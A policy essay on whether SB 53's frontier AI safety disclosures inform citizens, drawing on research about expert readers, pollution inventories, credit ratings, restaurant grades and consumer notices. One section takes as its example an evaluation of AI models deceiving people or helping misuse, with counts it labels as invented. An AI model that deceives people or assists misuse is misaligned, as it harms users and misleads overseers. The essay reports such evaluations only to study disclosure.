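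The more serious difficulty is that these customers care mainly about risks to themselves. A bank wants to know whether the model makes mistakes or leaks account details. It has little more reason than an individual subscriber to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people, and competing developers give careful customers only what they are willing to pay for. Even if every customer read the disclosures carefully, the market could leave this kind of risk largely unaddressed.

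### Specialists who raise an alarm

Oversight that relies on complaints needs far fewer readers. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. Congress can run "police patrols", actively looking for violations, or rely on "fire alarms", procedures that let outside groups complain when an agency departs from what Congress wanted. With fire alarms, the complainants do most of the monitoring, so Congress may be supervising efficiently even when it looks idle. Agencies may also behave better because they expect complaints.

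In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) describe how the political scientist Douglas Arnold extended this reasoning to voters. Challengers search an incumbent's voting record for anything damaging. Legislators know this, so they avoid votes that would later anger citizens who are not paying attention at the time. Arnold thought it fair to conclude that inattentive citizens control their legislators.

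In a 1998 talk at MIT, *Changing Concepts of Democracy*, the media scholar Michael Schudson described the kind of citizen who fits a system that relies on a few expert readers. He held up California's 1996 voter guide as the absurd end point of expecting every voter to study every issue. He proposed instead a "monitorial" citizen who scans the news and can be roused when something needs attention. His model was parents watching small children at a community pool, who look inactive and are not gathering information but are ready to act. He also defended headline news, pointing out that Paul Revere's warning about the redcoats was very short.

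This standard is more realistic than expecting people to read a system card, and people who meet it can still be informed. Someone who hears a well-founded warning about a chatbot, roughly understands it, forms a more accurate view and stops using the product has passed all four tests. But this person was uninformed before the warning, and could not tell whether the earlier silence meant that the product was safe or that nobody was checking. Schudson also conceded that monitorial citizens may not know what to do with what they know.

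Much depends on who raises the alarm. Cameron and Gordon call these people sentinels and review several ways they can mislead. Students complain to a professor about grades that are too low but never about grades that are too high, so a professor who relies on complaints hears about only one kind of error. A sentinel who reports every marginal lapse may find that people stop listening. In Cameron and Gordon's own analysis, election challengers can be very informative, but only if voters can verify the warning with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss it as fake.

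Warnings about AI will often be hard to verify. A company's rivals have an interest in publicising its failures, and groups that already consider the technology reckless may read wrongdoing into any system card. If one of them warns that a model can help make a pathogen, a voter has no easy way to check, and SB 53 allows developers to redact the kind of evidence that would settle the matter. Mandatory publication does help when a warning quotes a developer's own published admission, because anybody can look up the passage and the developer can hardly call it a fabrication.

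SB 53 depends heavily on people noticing problems and raising the alarm. Americans for Responsible Innovation counted this against the law, but by McCubbins and Schwartz's reasoning it could be a sensible use of public money. The greater weakness is that these people can see little, because the incident reports are confidential.

### Annual reports that hardly anyone downloads

Company reporting is the longest-running example of disclosure that works through specialists. American public companies file an annual report, called a 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which posts it in an online database, EDGAR. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) counts requests for these reports using the database's server logs from 2003 to 2012. The average publicly traded company's report drew only 28.4 requests immediately after filing. Reports from companies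 without publicly traded shares drew almost as many. Loughran and McDonald concluded that investors generally don't do fundamental research on the shares they buy.

The logs exclude people who obtained the filing through a financial data service such as Bloomberg, so actual readership was higher. It was still tiny compared with the number of people who own shares.

A small readership may still be enough for a company's share price to reflect what it discloses. *Sophisticated Investor Attention and Market Reaction to Earnings Announcements* (2019) compared human downloads of company filings with share price movements between 2003 and 2016. When more people had downloaded a company's filings before it announced its earnings, the announcement surprised investors less, and the price drifted less in the following weeks. Both patterns suggest that the price already reflected much of the news. Downloads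 may not fully explain this, since companies that attract many downloads probably attract more analysts too. Prices can also lag behind disclosures, because investors often take months to work out what a change in the wording of an annual report implies.

Twenty-eight readers can matter here because one reader with enough money can move a share price alone, whereas careful shoppers need others to join them. A fund manager who discovers that a share is overpriced can profit by selling it, and the sale lowers the price for everybody. A pensioner who buys the share the next day pays a fairer price without having learned anything about the company.

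### The Toxics Release Inventory

Pollution is a closer comparison with AI, because the harm falls on neighbours rather than on investors or customers. Since 1987, American law has required manufacturing plants that exceed a set threshold to report how much of each listed toxic substance they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory, the first record of its kind.

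Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, asked whether the first figures, released in June 1989, were news to journalists and investors. The higher a company's figures, the more likely newspapers were to write about its pollution. To measure the effect on investors, Hamilton estimated how each company's share price would have moved on the release day given the overall market's movement, and attributed the rest of the change to the release. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. That is a small loss for a large manufacturer, but it implies that investors had not already known or guessed the figures.

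Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. The EPA credited publication of the data, followed by the work of citizens' groups and the news media. *Press and Leaks* (Campa 2012) compared plants that had many newspapers nearby with plants that had few, in a sample of 25,523 plants between 1998 and 2009. Plants with more newspapers nearby received more coverage of their emissions and emitted less. Campa argues that managers respond to the threat of coverage, so a plant may cut its emissions before any journalist writes about it.

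This is the best evidence that a duty to publish can change conduct even if nobody outside the plant reads the figures. Managers who fear coverage must still believe that somebody might read them. Only self-examination needs no potential outside reader. Plants that had never added up their toxic releases had to do so, and the totals may have surprised their managers.

Later research cast doubt on how much disclosure had contributed to the decline in releases. Plants faced other pollution rules in the same years, which could have reduced releases even without disclosure. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) set out to test the common belief that disclosure had reduced them. Bui linked oil refineries' reports to census data on each plant and used differences between states to look for the cause of the decline.

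Some of the reported fall may also not have been real. Plants report their own figures, and the law allows them to estimate releases they have not measured. A plant that drops just below the threshold disappears from the inventory even if it still pollutes nearly as much as before. In 2006, Hamilton and the political scientist Scott de Marchi compared the reports with readings from EPA monitors and found that concentrations in the air had not always fallen as steeply as the reported figures. They could check this only because the EPA measured the air independently of the companies.

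There is some evidence that local residents learned from the inventory too. The economist Nicholas Sanders studied house prices after the EPA added new data and concluded that households had revised their beliefs about local pollution, although earlier studies had found no effect on household behaviour. If Sanders is right, the inventory informed some ordinary people by giving them a figure for a nearby plant.

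### What AI disclosure has instead

Much of this success depended on numbers that outsiders could compare. A journalist with the inventory could rank a county's plants by the weight of their releases. An analyst can compare two companies' profits because both follow the same accounting rules. California's AI frameworks have no common unit, so even a specialist has to interpret a good deal before comparing two companies.

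Financial analysts are also paid to find things in filings that others have missed, but there is no obvious way to profit from noticing a weak safeguard in a system card. The people who read AI documents closely do so for a newsletter, an advocacy group, a university or a developer's competitor, and they may not keep doing it.

A share price can carry some safety information, as Hamilton's results show, but it reflects only what a failure would cost the company's owners. Suppose a release of toxic waste does $1 billion of damage and the company expects to pay $50 million of it. Investors have reason to care about the $50 million. The gap could be much larger for an AI catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth. A rising share price is therefore very weak evidence that a developer's models are safe.

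Liability and outside audits make financial reports more believable. Investors who lose money because of a misleading statement can sue the company. SB 53's ban on misleading statements is weaker, because a citizen who relied on a false safety claim cannot sue under the statute.

AI has an advantage over both earlier cases because only a handful of developers train frontier models. Campa's data covered more than 25,000 plants, and thousands of companies file annual reports. A few dozen competent people could read everything the AI developers publish, but they would have too little independent evidence to check it against.

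### When the company pays the checker

Relying on experts can go badly wrong when the experts depend on the companies they assess. Credit rating agencies such as Moody's study the documents behind a bond and condense them into a grade, so investors don't have to read them. The company that issues the bond normally pays for the grade, and it can switch to another agency if it expects a better grade there.

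Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave their highest grade, triple-A, to enormous numbers of securities built from home loans. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given that grade to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those it rated triple-A in 2006, 83% were eventually downgraded. Issuers' payments to the agencies were not the only cause, because the agencies also used poor models of the housing market. But an agency that built a stricter model risked losing customers to one that did not.

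Credit rating agencies had standard grades, professional staff and a paying market, which is more than AI evaluators have today. Yet an investor who saw a triple-A grade may have been worse off than one who saw no grade, because the grade gave the investor a reason to stop looking.

The same conflict is possible in AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observed in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that some outside evaluators of prominent models are the developer's contractors. They wanted the public to know whether the developer had paid the evaluator, whether it had limited what the evaluator could disclose, and how much time and access it had allowed. SB 53 requires a short account of outside evaluators' involvement, which could omit all of these details.

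According to Bommasani and colleagues, companies' terms of service often prohibit research into a model's safety flaws, so evaluators without a contract risk losing access or facing legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for legal protection for this work. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between good access on the developer's terms and independence with hardly any access.

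California is slowly beginning to regulate AI auditors. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two laws. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of auditors with state credentials, and the criteria for choosing them are due in May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and sets standards for their independence. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification. The reporter Khari Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, noted in October that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

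### Trust but verify

California's policy advisers had a version of the expert-reader argument in mind from the start. Bommasani and colleagues called transparency an instrumental goal that lays a foundation for accountability but is often insufficient without verification. By their slogan, "trust but verify", they meant that a state should use developers' superior knowledge of their own models and have someone else check their claims.

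Government officials are important readers of these disclosures because they need information about models when they buy AI services, write new rules and decide which companies to investigate. The California Report also predicts a "race to the top", in which companies adopt better practices because any departure from them would be visible. This requires outsiders to be able to tell whether a company's practices are good or only well described. The report's energy case shows why it insists on checking. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming quite accurately while the company publicly described such projections as speculative.

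Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) described SB 53's measures as "evidence-generating transparency" in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. A year later, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, developed the argument in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which begins with a dilemma. If policymakers act too early, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasoning behind it, while government bodies verify their claims.

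This is a good argument for SB 53 as a first step. It does not depend on ordinary people reading the disclosures. It also offers a reason for the vague framework requirements, since officials may learn more from seeing how different companies approach the same risk than from forcing them all to follow one untested method. The evidence could improve a later law even if no company changed its behaviour.

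SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims, since it gives officials neither routine audits nor an automatic right to see redacted passages. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the state must strengthen its evaluation system and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Brundage and colleagues (2026), who argue for independent audits, write that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Illinois will try to provide a reliable way to do so from 2028.

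There are also few experts, and some move into government or AI companies. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had joined the California office that receives SB 53's confidential reports, another had joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers had gone to OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* discloses these moves, and all three people had finished their work on it before they moved. Such moves spread useful knowledge, but they also mean that the experts the public relies on may be judging former colleagues or possible employers.

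Even if California solves these problems, its citizens may not learn anything. An official could read a confidential incident report, find a flaw in a developer's safeguards and persuade the company to fix it. Every user would be safer without knowing there had been a danger. This oversight would be successful but would fail all four tests of an informed citizen. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a related criticism of SB 53. It rates the law strong on the volume of disclosure but finds no provision for checking whether anyone understands or absorbs the information.

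Someone who cares only about safety could accept that result. But voters also have to judge the officials who do the verifying, and they can't easily tell a governor who ignores alarming reports from one who has received none. Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should often give priority to disclosure to the public, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm. People can notice harm more easily if they have some idea what to look for, but few of them will get that from documents written for specialists.

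## The case that a short standard format can inform people directly

Anybody can read a calorie count on a menu or a letter grade in a restaurant window in about a second. People who favour disclosures this short can accept that almost nobody will read a 200-page system card. They argue that lawmakers asked for the wrong document, and that a few well-chosen facts in a standard format could inform citizens without help from experts.

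### Facts at the moment of choice

This approach is usually called targeted transparency. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) describe it as compulsory disclosure that governments use to pursue a specific goal when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. One of their examples is the American law that put calories on menus, which aimed to get both restaurants and their customers to help reduce obesity.

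Fung, Graham and Weil had set out the theory at greater length in an earlier book, *Full Disclosure* (2007), which examined 18 policies, including company accounts, nutrition labels and school report cards. They describe successful disclosure as a chain reaction. A company publishes a fact, people notice it while making a decision they had to make anyway, and some of them choose differently. The company sees its customers' behaviour change and improves its product to win them back.

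Companies can break this chain as easily as readers can. The Transparency Policy Project, the Harvard research group that the three scholars ran, lists the main obstacles as people's cognitive limits, firms that game the system, and a lack of real choice. Even a perfectly clear label achieves little if customers have no alternative.

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung and colleagues found that the information disclosed under existing laws was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. They agree with Ben-Shahar and Schneider about these failures but disagree about the remedy. They think a law can succeed if it starts from what ordinary people need and keeps ahead of companies looking for loopholes.

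California's SB 53 requires companies to publish seven basic facts about every new model on their websites. These facts are short and standard, but none is a safety result, and someone signing up for a chatbot has no reason to look for them there.

### Restaurant grades

For years, the best evidence for short disclosures came from Los Angeles. In November 1997, a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county's supervisors voted unanimously to make restaurants display a card with the grade from their latest health inspection, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for many years, but until then diners had not seen the results at the door.

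For *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie collected every inspection result in the county from 1996 to 1998, the revenue of 13,544 restaurants from confidential tax data, and hospital admissions across California. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the change, a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A took in 5% more on average than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

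The revenue figures suggest that diners noticed the grades and acted on them, and the higher scores suggest that restaurants responded. But scores can also rise because inspectors become more generous, so Jin and Leslie relied on the fall in illness to show that kitchens had become cleaner.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). Ho and colleagues had believed the result themselves. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding county, they noticed that hospital admissions fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20% fall reliably, so they went back to the Los Angeles data.

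Jin and Leslie used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the records to cover 1983 to 2009 and found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California in the years before the grades were introduced, with admissions in Los Angeles peaking around 1994. Illness then declined across the region, including in counties that never changed their grading policy. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to those counties, as if grades had also begun there in 1998, they found the same apparent benefit.

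The method is to compare the change in one place with the change in another and attribute the difference to the policy. Admissions for foodborne illness fell by roughly 17% both in Los Angeles, after the grades appeared, and in the rest of Southern California, so none of the decline can be attributed to the grades.

Jin and Leslie had also used a second comparison, with other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, that clean kitchens should not affect. But their equation assumed that foodborne illness and these disorders followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. With Southern California as the comparison, correcting this assumption changed the estimated effect from a 24% reduction to a 2% increase, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ho and colleagues still found a smaller reduction when they compared Los Angeles with all of California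 and kept the original list of diseases. It was no longer statistically significant once they added campylobacter, one of the two leading causes of foodborne illness, which Jin and Leslie had left out.

Jin and Leslie (2019), replying to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, defended the original conclusion. They confirmed that the decline in Los Angeles was pronounced compared with central and Northern California but insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That would explain the figures only if the grades had helped the neighbours about as much as Los Angeles, and Ho and colleagues had looked for such spillovers and found no significant sign of them. A further response, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne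 Illness*, reports that adding just two earlier years of data to Jin and Leslie's new analysis removes the evidence of an effect. The salmonella outbreak is the more convincing explanation for the decline.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so those findings stand. But the scores are harder to interpret without the fall in illness. An inspector who knows that a B will cost a restaurant 5% of its revenue has a reason to round up its score. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) had already examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions. The Transparency Policy Project acknowledges that this research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring among New York's inspectors.

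The evidence that diners respond to grades is stronger, and some of it comes from San Francisco. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes work with the city and the review site Yelp, which began to show hygiene scores on restaurants' pages. Intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A special alert on the worst offenders' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to earn a second one. People used the city's existing scores more when they appeared on the page where they were choosing a restaurant, and more again when the bad scores stood out.

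People can act on a grade without having accurate beliefs about what it means. A diner who avoids a restaurant because it has a B has used the information, but may think the food there is far more dangerous than it is. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, observed that little was known about what people learn from such ratings.

Los Angeles also had a large advantage over anyone who wants to grade AI models, because county inspectors already visited and scored each restaurant about twice a year. The new rule only had to make the scores visible. No official inspects frontier models on a common scale. Private groups grade AI companies, but a compulsory grade would have to be based on inspections, and setting those up would be much harder than designing the card.

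### Loans, card statements and privacy notices

Short notices about credit are a useful test because researchers can track what people do with their money afterwards. A payday loan is a small advance that the borrower repays from the next pay cheque, for a fixed fee of about $15 to $17 per $100. This is equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 400%. American law already required lenders to disclose that rate, but in a telephone survey of 185 borrowers, about half said they did not know it. Many of the others gave a figure close to the fee, as if a charge of $17 per $100 for two weeks were 17% a year.

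Bertrand and Morse (2009), in *Information Disclosure, Cognitive Biases and Payday Borrowing*, tried to inform borrowers better by printing messages on the envelope in which the lender handed over the cash. They ran the experiment in 77 stores of a national chain, across 11 states, for two weeks each. On randomly chosen days, customers received either the usual envelope or one printed with one of three messages. The first compared the loan's annual interest rate with the rates on a credit card, a car loan and a subprime mortgage. The second added up the fees in dollars. A borrower would pay $45 to keep a $300 loan for two weeks and $270 to keep renewing it for three months, compared with $15 on a credit card. The third showed how long borrowers typically took to repay.

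The message that added up the dollars worked best. In each pay period over roughly the next four months, customers who had seen it were 5.9 percentage points less likely to borrow from the chain, a fall of about 11% from the 54% rate among customers with the plain envelope. The effect took at least one pay period to reach full strength, presumably because people needed time to save enough to clear the debt. Borrowers without a college education responded more strongly to the messages, which is some reason to hope that short disclosures will reach beyond the well informed.

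The trial has several limits. Only 1,441 of the 6,538 borrowers staff approached agreed to take part. The chain's records don't show loans from competitors, although the effect was about as large in the few stores with no rival in the same postal area. Bertrand and Morse reached too few participants by telephone to find out how much of the message they remembered, so the experiment measured a change in behaviour, and any change in knowledge has to be inferred.

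Credit Slips' *Disclosure 2.5* (2013), a post on a blog about credit and bankruptcy, raises a more serious problem, which is that the lender didn't change its behaviour during the experiment. This lender had agreed to take part, but one facing a permanent legal duty would have a strong incentive to weaken the message, for instance by offering a discount on the next loan or reassuring borrowers at the counter.

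A much larger study examined a notice that did become law. Since February 2010, American credit card statements have had to show how long it will take, and how much it will cost, to repay the balance with only minimum payments. They must also show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in three years. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2015) used data on 160 million accounts to compare consumer cards with small business cards, which were very similar but exempt from the law.

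The notice raised the share of account holders paying at the three-year rate by 0.4 percentage points, from a base of 5.3%. Agarwal and colleagues found no change in overall payments, and estimated that the notice saved borrowers at most $57 million a year in interest. The same law limited the fees that banks could charge, which saved consumers $11.9 billion a year, more than 200 times as much. The comparison is imperfect because the two measures dealt with different costs, but a legislator with time for only one should have chosen the fee limits.

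It is hard to say why the envelope had so much more effect than the statement. People who make minimum payments may be unable to afford more. Many customers who banked online saw the new figures only if they opened the full statement, so some may never have seen them. The payday message also reached people as they took out a loan, and its comparison was stark. The contrast does show that a law can require a short notice with sensible numbers and still change very little.

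Simplified privacy notices have a worse record. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (2016), Ben-Shahar and another law professor, Adam Chilton, showed people either a conventional privacy notice or a version that followed the usual advice on simplification. They then asked for intimate information, including details of people's sexual behaviour. The simpler notices had little or no effect on what people understood, what they thought their rights were, or how much they were willing to reveal.

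This result is a problem for targeted transparency, because the notices were short and appeared just before the decision. The most likely explanation is that readers could not tell what the information would mean in practice. Someone who learns that a loan will cost $270 knows what they stand to lose, but someone who reads that their data will be shared with third parties cannot picture a particular harm. A statement about catastrophic AI risk is more like the sentence about data than the loan fee.

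### Short documents about AI

Researchers have started to test whether similar formats work for AI. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page card that describes an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards and data, and gives a contact for complaints. They compared it with a longer report containing the same information. Their 235 participants were 65 software developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 ordinary Americans who matched the population in age, sex and race.

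Each person used the card for one imaginary supermarket system and the report for another. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout and the other read number plates in the car park. The ordinary participants had to email the people who had installed the system and either ask them to remove it or thank them for it, giving reasons. The experts wrote a recommendation to an ethics committee. Two members of the research team then scored every email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document its writer had used.

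| Group | Email score with the card | Email score with the report | Time with the card | Time with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 2.92 | 1.91 | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Developers | 3.53 | 2.17 | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 40 s |
| Compliance experts | 3.59 | 2.31 | 7 min 24 s | 9 min 55 s |

Everyone scored higher and worked faster with the card than with the report. Ordinary people with the card even scored higher than professional developers with the report. This should worry companies that write long documents assuming that experts, at least, will cope with them.

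The ordinary participants' average of 2.92 is still only the middle of the scale. The scoring may also have favoured the card. A high mark required a clear recommendation and arguments about matters such as risks and safeguards, which the card sets out under separate headings. A writer could follow these headings one by one and produce an email that scored well without understanding how likely any of the risks was. Bogucka and colleagues did not test whether people's beliefs became more accurate, so the experiment gives evidence about understanding and use but can't settle whether the card informed anyone in the full sense.

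The participants were also paid to read, so the study doesn't show that a shopper would stop to look at the card. Researchers with no stake in the supermarket wrote the card, whereas an AI developer would be describing its own product. According to earlier research that Bogucka and colleagues cite, developers who fill in "model cards" on Hugging Face tend to concentrate on how they trained the model and neglect its evaluations and environmental impact. If the boxes on a standard form are optional, developers will probably write mostly about the topics they prefer.

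Short formats may also reduce trust. Bogucka and colleagues summarise a 2023 experiment in which Vanessa Bracamonte and others showed non-experts longer and shorter versions of an AI model card. People found the longer ones harder to understand, but the shorter ones made them trust the AI slightly less. Some participants in the supermarket study reacted similarly, and one developer suspected that something must be missing from such a simple card. A company might take this as a reason to write more, but it could equally be a healthy response from readers who correctly notice that a summary leaves things out. Researchers can't tell which from a measure of trust unless they also know how much trust the system deserved.

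Both studies concern either AI systems with a specific job or short, general descriptions of a model. A frontier model can write a wedding speech or look for flaws in a bank's software, so there is no single use to assess on a card. The supermarket card could also take its headline rating from the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by level of risk, but there is no agreed scale like that for the abilities of frontier models.

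### One safety finding in three layers

A developer could get round some of these problems by writing each finding at several lengths, so that readers can stop when they have had enough. A finding from June 2026 shows how this might work. In the announcement *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, similar to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8. Misaligned behaviour here includes deception by the model and cooperation with users who want to misuse it. The first layer could be a single sentence:

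> Anthropic tested Mythos 5 for behaviour such as deceiving people or helping them do harm, and found a low overall level, similar to that of its earlier model Opus 4.8.

Most people could follow this sentence. It identifies the tester and gives a comparison, although the comparison means little to someone who has never heard of Opus 4.8. The sentence loses any sense of scale, because "low" might mean one bad answer in a hundred or one in a million. A low overall level could also hide a few very serious acts.

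A short paragraph can supply the scale, preferably as a count. Bogucka and colleagues note that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". The two counts in this version are invented to show the format:

> In 1,000 test conversations, Mythos 5 deceived someone or helped with a harmful request 12 times. Opus 4.8 did so 13 times. Anthropic designed and ran the tests itself, and used software to score them. The rate in everyday use could be higher or lower.

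Readers now have something definite to remember, but they could also misread it in new ways. The gap of one case between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is too small to mean anything, because with counts this low, two rounds of tests on the same model would typically differ by about five. Many readers would still conclude that Mythos 5 is a little safer. In these counts, a trivial lie and help with a weapon are one event each. Readers may also compare the results with those of other companies, which would have used different conversations, so a rival with 6 cases in 1,000 might have a better model or an easier test.

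The company would also have to publish a count. If it reports only an average score on its own scale, nobody outside the company can work out how many conversations went badly or write this paragraph. A law that required counts would therefore help journalists as well as citizens, even if the counts appeared only in the long document.

The last layer is a pointer:

> For the full results, see section 6.2.3.1 of the system card.

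The section leaves out almost nothing, but it is part of a 319-page document, and very few of the people who saw the first sentence will open it. It still lets a sceptic check whether the two shorter versions are fair, and a company that knows someone can check will probably write them more carefully.

Layers don't solve the problem of inconsistent wording. In July, the system card for another model stated that Anthropic had assessed Fable 5, the version of the same model with more safeguards, as posing "very low alignment risk". The September card then raised the risk to "low". Someone who read only the top layer that summer would have seen "low", then "very low", then "low" again, with no way to know that the first rating described behaviour in tests while the other two described the chance of a catastrophe, or that the risk had gone up in September. A standard format would need to define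 each word and require a plain statement when a risk has gone up.

### Whose choice a label would guide

A label of this kind could help people with risks they run themselves. According to the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's safeguards send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, and anyone who uses a Fable model must agree to have their data kept for 30 days for safety monitoring. A biology student or a lawyer with confidential files might well choose a different product after reading that. One participant in focus groups held by Bogucka and colleagues sensibly suggested showing such facts on the screen just before a new user of a service like ChatGPT finishes registering. This would be classic targeted transparency, but SB 53 does not require anything like it.

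The catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers fit the theory much less well. A diner who chooses a restaurant with an A is less likely to get food poisoning, whatever other diners do, but choosing the safest chatbot does almost nothing to protect the customer from a catastrophe. Customers could still reward the safer company out of concern for others, as some shoppers do with fair-trade coffee. But however good the label, everyone here faces the obstacle that Fung and colleagues call a lack of real choice.

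Citizens can act on a shared danger by voting or complaining, but they would need a different label from the one shoppers need. A ranking of developers is useful to a shopper, but voters have to decide whether the industry as a whole needs stricter rules. They would learn more from a consistent yearly measure that shows whether the danger is growing. The emails in the supermarket experiment are some of the only evidence on this kind of use, since the ordinary participants were objecting to a system or supporting it, and the card helped them make their case.

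It is harder to get the information to people at the right time. The restaurant card works because everyone the kitchen might harm passes it in the window before eating. An AI catastrophe could harm people who have never used a chatbot just as easily as subscribers, and those people would never see a disclosure on a registration screen.

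## The case that disclosure can leave the public misinformed

Some philosophers and psychologists think an extra disclosure can leave people with less accurate beliefs than they had before. If they are right, the documents that SB 53 requires could mislead citizens even if they contain no false sentences. People who rely on expert readers and people who prefer short labels both tend to assume that an extra disclosure will, at worst, do nothing.

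### Information that people can judge

*Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpted from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's BBC Reith Lectures (2002), examines two decades in which Britain required its schools, hospitals and universities to publish more and more about themselves. Supporters hoped this openness would restore public trust. O'Neill thought they had confused secrecy with deception, because publication ends secrecy but people can still deceive others in public.

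She distinguished between information that is available and information that its audience can judge. A league table or a safety report is available if anyone can download it. To judge it, people must be able to trace a claim to a particular source and have some way to check whether that source is honest and reliable. In conversation they do this by asking questions and seeing how the answers hold up. Reading the same claim in a second newspaper is not such a check, because both papers may have copied it from the same place.

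Anthropic's rating of a catastrophic risk as "low" meets half of this standard. Readers can see who made the claim, but nobody outside the company can easily repeat the tests or question the staff who made the judgement. Readers may believe the rating because it sounds official or dismiss it because a company wrote it, regardless of whether it is true.

O'Neill also thought that publicity could make people less honest. Someone who knows that the public will read their report may play down the sensitive parts, just as head teachers write bland references when they expect the pupil to see them. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, worries that experts who are unwilling to invent a public justification may start acting only on reasons that outsiders can follow, and so do their jobs worse. A safety team might, for example, choose a test that is easy to explain over one that would reveal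 more.

These arguments rest on principle and example, with little measurement to support them. O'Neill observed that trust seemed to have declined as openness increased, but in the same lectures she questioned whether trust had fallen at all, since people who tell pollsters they distrust institutions still rely on them. The supposed decline is therefore weak evidence that openness damages trust, though the distinction between available and assessable information doesn't depend on trust having declined.

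O'Neill still wanted institutions to account for themselves rather than operate in secret. They would answer to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it, which is close to what Illinois will ask of its auditors. In the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*, she described the aim as matching trust to trustworthiness. By that standard, a disclosure does harm if it makes people trust a careless company more, even if the disclosure is popular.

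### Notices that reassure people who never open them

A privacy policy describes what a website does with its visitors' data, which may include selling it. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) reports six national surveys from 2003 to 2015 that asked American internet users what it means when a website has such a policy. Of those who gave a definite answer, 54% to 73% believed that the site would keep their information confidential, or at least would not share it without permission. Turow told the Pew Research Center that many people look only at the label, and the words "privacy policy" sound to them like a promise of protection.

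People who misread the label were also more satisfied with the law. In 2012, 62% of them agreed that existing laws and company practices protected consumers' privacy reasonably well, compared with 40% of those who understood the label. Misreading the label may not have caused the satisfaction, since someone who already believes the law protects privacy could reasonably infer that a privacy policy does too.

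The misunderstanding seems to have become less common. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023), in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, put the 2015 statement to 2,014 adults in 2022. Of these, 33% got it wrong, 44% got it right and 23% didn't know. Excluding those who didn't know, as the earlier study did, 43% were wrong, down from 63% in 2015. Some of that fall may reflect a change of method, because the earlier surveys used telephone interviews and nearly everyone in 2022 answered online.

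Misreading a notice doesn't necessarily make people complacent, either. After decades of privacy policies, 80% of respondents in the 2022 survey thought that what companies learned about them online could harm them, and 79% said it was urgent for Congress to regulate the use of personal information.

Shorter notices can also give false comfort. Apple requires app makers to describe their use of data in a standard label, much like a nutrition label. The makers supply the information themselves, as AI developers do. According to Turow and colleagues, The Washington Post spot-checked some of these labels in January 2021, found inaccurate claims, and suggested that the labels gave users a false sense of security.

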